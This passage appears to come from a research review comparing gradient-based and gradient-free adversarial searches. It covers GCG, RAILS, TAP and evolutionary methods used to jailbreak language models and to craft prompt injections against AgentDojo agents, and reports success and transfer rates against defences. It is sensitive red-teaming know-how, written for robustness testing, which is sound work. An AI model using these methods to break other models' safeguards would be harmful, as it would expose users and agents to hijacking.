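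Alzantot and colleagues note that black-box methods based on estimated gradients have the same problem and often can't be applied directly to such defences. With the rounding above, raising a pixel from 0.50 to 0.51 changes nothing, so the measured slope is zero. A step of 0.1 would show the full effect. Evolutionary algorithms compare candidates that differ by large amounts, so they are less sensitive to small jumps in the score.

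Nonzero gradients can also be misleading. According to Alzantot and colleagues, training a network on examples from the fast gradient sign method can make its gradients point the wrong way. An attack that follows them misses nearby inputs that make the network fail. A gradient attack that finds no failures is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless a gradient-free search also finds none.

Gradient-based search is harder to use in driving simulators because planning rules, collisions and traffic lights come between the camera image and the car's movement, and many of these have no useful derivatives. But a tester could combine the two kinds of search. If the detector's weights are available, a gradient search could look for camera images that produce the harmful outputs MLCSHE finds.

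### Surrogate models

When a model's weights aren't public, a transfer attack can compute gradients on a substitute, or *surrogate*, model. The surrogate can be an existing open model or a network trained on the tested model's answers. The attack works only if the two models fail in similar ways.

Hofer and colleagues measured this for *prompt injection*, in which an AI agent reads an email, web page or other document containing hidden instructions and carries them out instead of the user's task. They ran the agents in AgentDojo, a simulated environment with tasks such as office work, banking and travel booking, which automatically checks whether the agent performed the attacker's action. They used GCG to produce injections on the open model Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models. They optimised each "universal" injection over many tasks and each "single-task" injection for one.

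| Tested model | Single-task | Universal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The injections were chosen because they had worked on the source model, so the first row overstates GCG's usual success. They transferred fairly well within the Qwen family and almost not at all outside it.

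Gradient-free search has the advantage that it can combine surrogates that divide text into tokens differently. It can add the models' scores whatever their vocabularies, whereas GCG's derivatives refer to one model's vocabulary and cannot meaningfully be added to those from a model with a different one. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) used this in RAILS, a random local search that tests each candidate string on several open models. Adding a model with a different vocabulary raised the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo from 12.2 to 22.0 per cent.

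The RAILS strings had a transfer rate of 51.2 per cent on Gemini Pro, compared with 12.5 per cent for GCG. But the GCG figure seems to come from earlier work, and RAILS could try up to 20 strings per request after a judge model had filtered them. The closed models in this test are also several generations old.

### Matched comparisons on images

On images, a fair test runs both kinds of search on the same networks, with the same limit on how much each image can change. AutoAttack, a widely used robustness test that Croce and Hein published in 2020, does this with three gradient-based attacks and the gradient-free Square Attack. It counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. If Square Attack breaks images that the gradient-based attacks could not, masked gradients are a likely explanation.

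The evolutionary studies described earlier mostly compare black-box methods with each other. Qiu and colleagues, for example, included no gradient attack, so their results don't show how much worse a search does without gradients. As a rough comparison, a PGD run of 40 steps takes about as much computation as 120 queries. At the strictest limit Qiu and colleagues tested, 0.01 on ResNet-50, CMA-ES averaged 1,882 queries when it succeeded and 3,219 over all images, equivalent to about 16 and 27 PGD runs. This compares only computation, since they did not measure PGD's success rate on these images.

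### Matched comparisons on language models

Published comparisons of text searches are hard to interpret. Each new method comes with its own models, settings and additions, such as a different loss, so the contribution of the search algorithm is unclear (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026, *TROPT*). Four recent comparisons hold more of these factors constant.

| Comparison | Held constant | With gradients | Without gradients |
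|---|---|---|---|
| *Claudini*: forcing random tokens (loss, lower is better) | Computation | GCG: 4.43 | Genetic algorithm: 10.51 |
| Nurlanov and colleagues: jailbreaks of Llama 2 | Evaluations and string length | GCG: 45% | Local search: 42% |
| Hofer and colleagues: injections on Qwen3-4B, two task areas | Everything except the choice of replacements | GCG: about 25% | Random replacements: about 33% |
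| Hofer and colleagues: injections on Qwen3-4B, all tasks | Tested model and tasks | GCG: 24.1% | Tree search: 45.2% |

*Claudini* (2026) compares 33 methods on the harmless task of making a model output ten randomly chosen tokens. Every method could change 15 input tokens and had the same computing budget on each of five models. Backward passes counted toward the budget only for methods that used them, so the budget was fair to gradient-free methods. The best gradient-free method was LLS, a genetic algorithm by Lapid, Langberg and Sipper. GCG had a lower loss than LLS on all five models, and the best existing gradient method had an average loss of 3.23.

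Several gradient-based methods did worse than LLS, and the worst of them had an average loss of 17.77. Tuning GCG's settings reduced its loss from 4.43 to 3.26, almost as low as the best untuned method's. The test removed features that some methods rely on, such as judge models. *Claudini* warns that a low rank in this test doesn't mean a method is weak elsewhere.

The results of Nurlanov and colleagues seem to contradict this. Their local search, RAILS, keeps one string, tests random replacements and moves to the best, so it is close to GCG without the gradient. With 250,000 evaluations each, the two methods succeeded about equally often, given uncertainties of 4 to 5 percentage points. But in the random-token test, RAILS had an average loss of 13.01, much higher than GCG's.

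The discrepancy probably comes from the difference between the tasks. A random sequence has no pattern to exploit, so the search has to get all ten tokens right. A jailbreak can succeed as soon as the model begins its answer agreeably, and many different strings may achieve this, so precise search directions matter less. The budgets can't explain the discrepancy, because the computation allowed in the random-token test is enough for roughly 290,000 queries to a model with seven billion parameters.

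Nurlanov and colleagues found that how they chose among the strings mattered more than how the search produced them. Their success rate rose from 42 to 80 per cent when they changed the loss, selected candidates from the whole history of the search, tested them with a judge model and allowed several tries. GCG could use most of these additions too, so the higher rate is not evidence against using gradients.

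Hofer and colleagues ran the cleanest test of whether the gradient helps. They ran GCG twice with the same code and settings, once with its usual gradient-based shortlist of replacements and once with random replacements. The random version did at least as well. They suggest that the fitness surface for this task is too irregular for local slopes to help much. The test covered only two of the four task areas and one small model.

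Their larger comparison used Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which one language model writes and revises whole injections, a second scores them, and the search keeps up to eight of the best at each stage. It resembles an evolutionary algorithm with a language model as the mutation operator. On Qwen3-4B, universal injections from TAP succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time when GPT-5 wrote them and 10.7 per cent when the weaker GPT-5-mini did, compared with 24.1 per cent for GCG. The comparison therefore measures the writing model's knowledge of language as much as the value of searching without gradients.

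Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with four families of attack: gradient-based methods, reinforcement learning, search and human testers. Their search was a genetic algorithm in which a language model suggested the mutations. The success rate was above 90 per cent against most of the defences, although the papers that introduced those defences had mostly reported rates near zero. On one defence that adds an optimised prompt, reinforcement learning succeeded in 98 per cent of cases and gradient-based methods in 96 per cent.

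That is the only direct comparison between gradients and another family in Nasr and colleagues' main results. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work and set no common computing budget, because they wanted to know whether the defence could be broken at all. The results therefore don't rank the families. Still, they consider current gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly. On a selected subset, the genetic search succeeded in 69 per cent of cases. The human testers succeeded in all of them, but as a group of more than 500 people.

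### Comparing costs

No single measure of the resources an attack uses is fair to every method. A transfer attack may use no queries to the tested model but a large amount of computation on its surrogates, so counting only queries understates what it needs. Counting only computation leaves out the limits or charges that the provider of a closed model may place on queries. Neither measure includes the attacker's access to the model, which determines whether a gradient attack is possible.

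With the settings in the experiment by Hofer and colleagues, GCG tested 204,800 candidate strings per run and TAP tested about 100. The gap in running time was much smaller, with GCG taking 1.5 hours and TAP 0.6 hours. For universal injections, GCG took 21.9 hours and TAP 2.4 hours. But each TAP candidate also required a response from GPT-5 and a score from GPT-5-mini, and the running times don't measure how much computation those models used on the provider's machines.

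Success rates also depend on whether one success in several searches is enough. Against GPT-5, single-task and universal TAP had average success rates of 4.5 and 4.7 per cent. When Hofer and colleagues counted a task as broken if any of four searches succeeded, the rates rose to about 14 and 30 per cent. The universal injections worked on more tasks but less reliably on each.

Search methods also differ in the variety of failures they find. A gradient attack follows one path from each starting point, so it needs different starting points to find different failures. Methods that keep an archive of prompts select directly for variety. Other gradient-free searches can lack it. In the RAILS experiments, the strings with the lowest loss were often near copies from the same local optimum. Replacing half of them with the best strings from randomly chosen stages of the search raised the success rate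 in validation from about 78 to 86 per cent. Counting near copies as separate failures would hide this lack of variety.

None of these comparisons includes a divided evolutionary search, so they can't show how much of the gradient's advantage division would recover. DeepSpeech, the open-source recogniser on which Zheng and colleagues tested Occam, would be a good system for measuring this. A tester could run PGD, an undivided evolution strategy and a divided one on the same recordings, with the same target phrases and noise limit. The two evolutionary searches would get the same number of queries and the same feedback, and the PGD result would show how small a change a search can find with the gradient.
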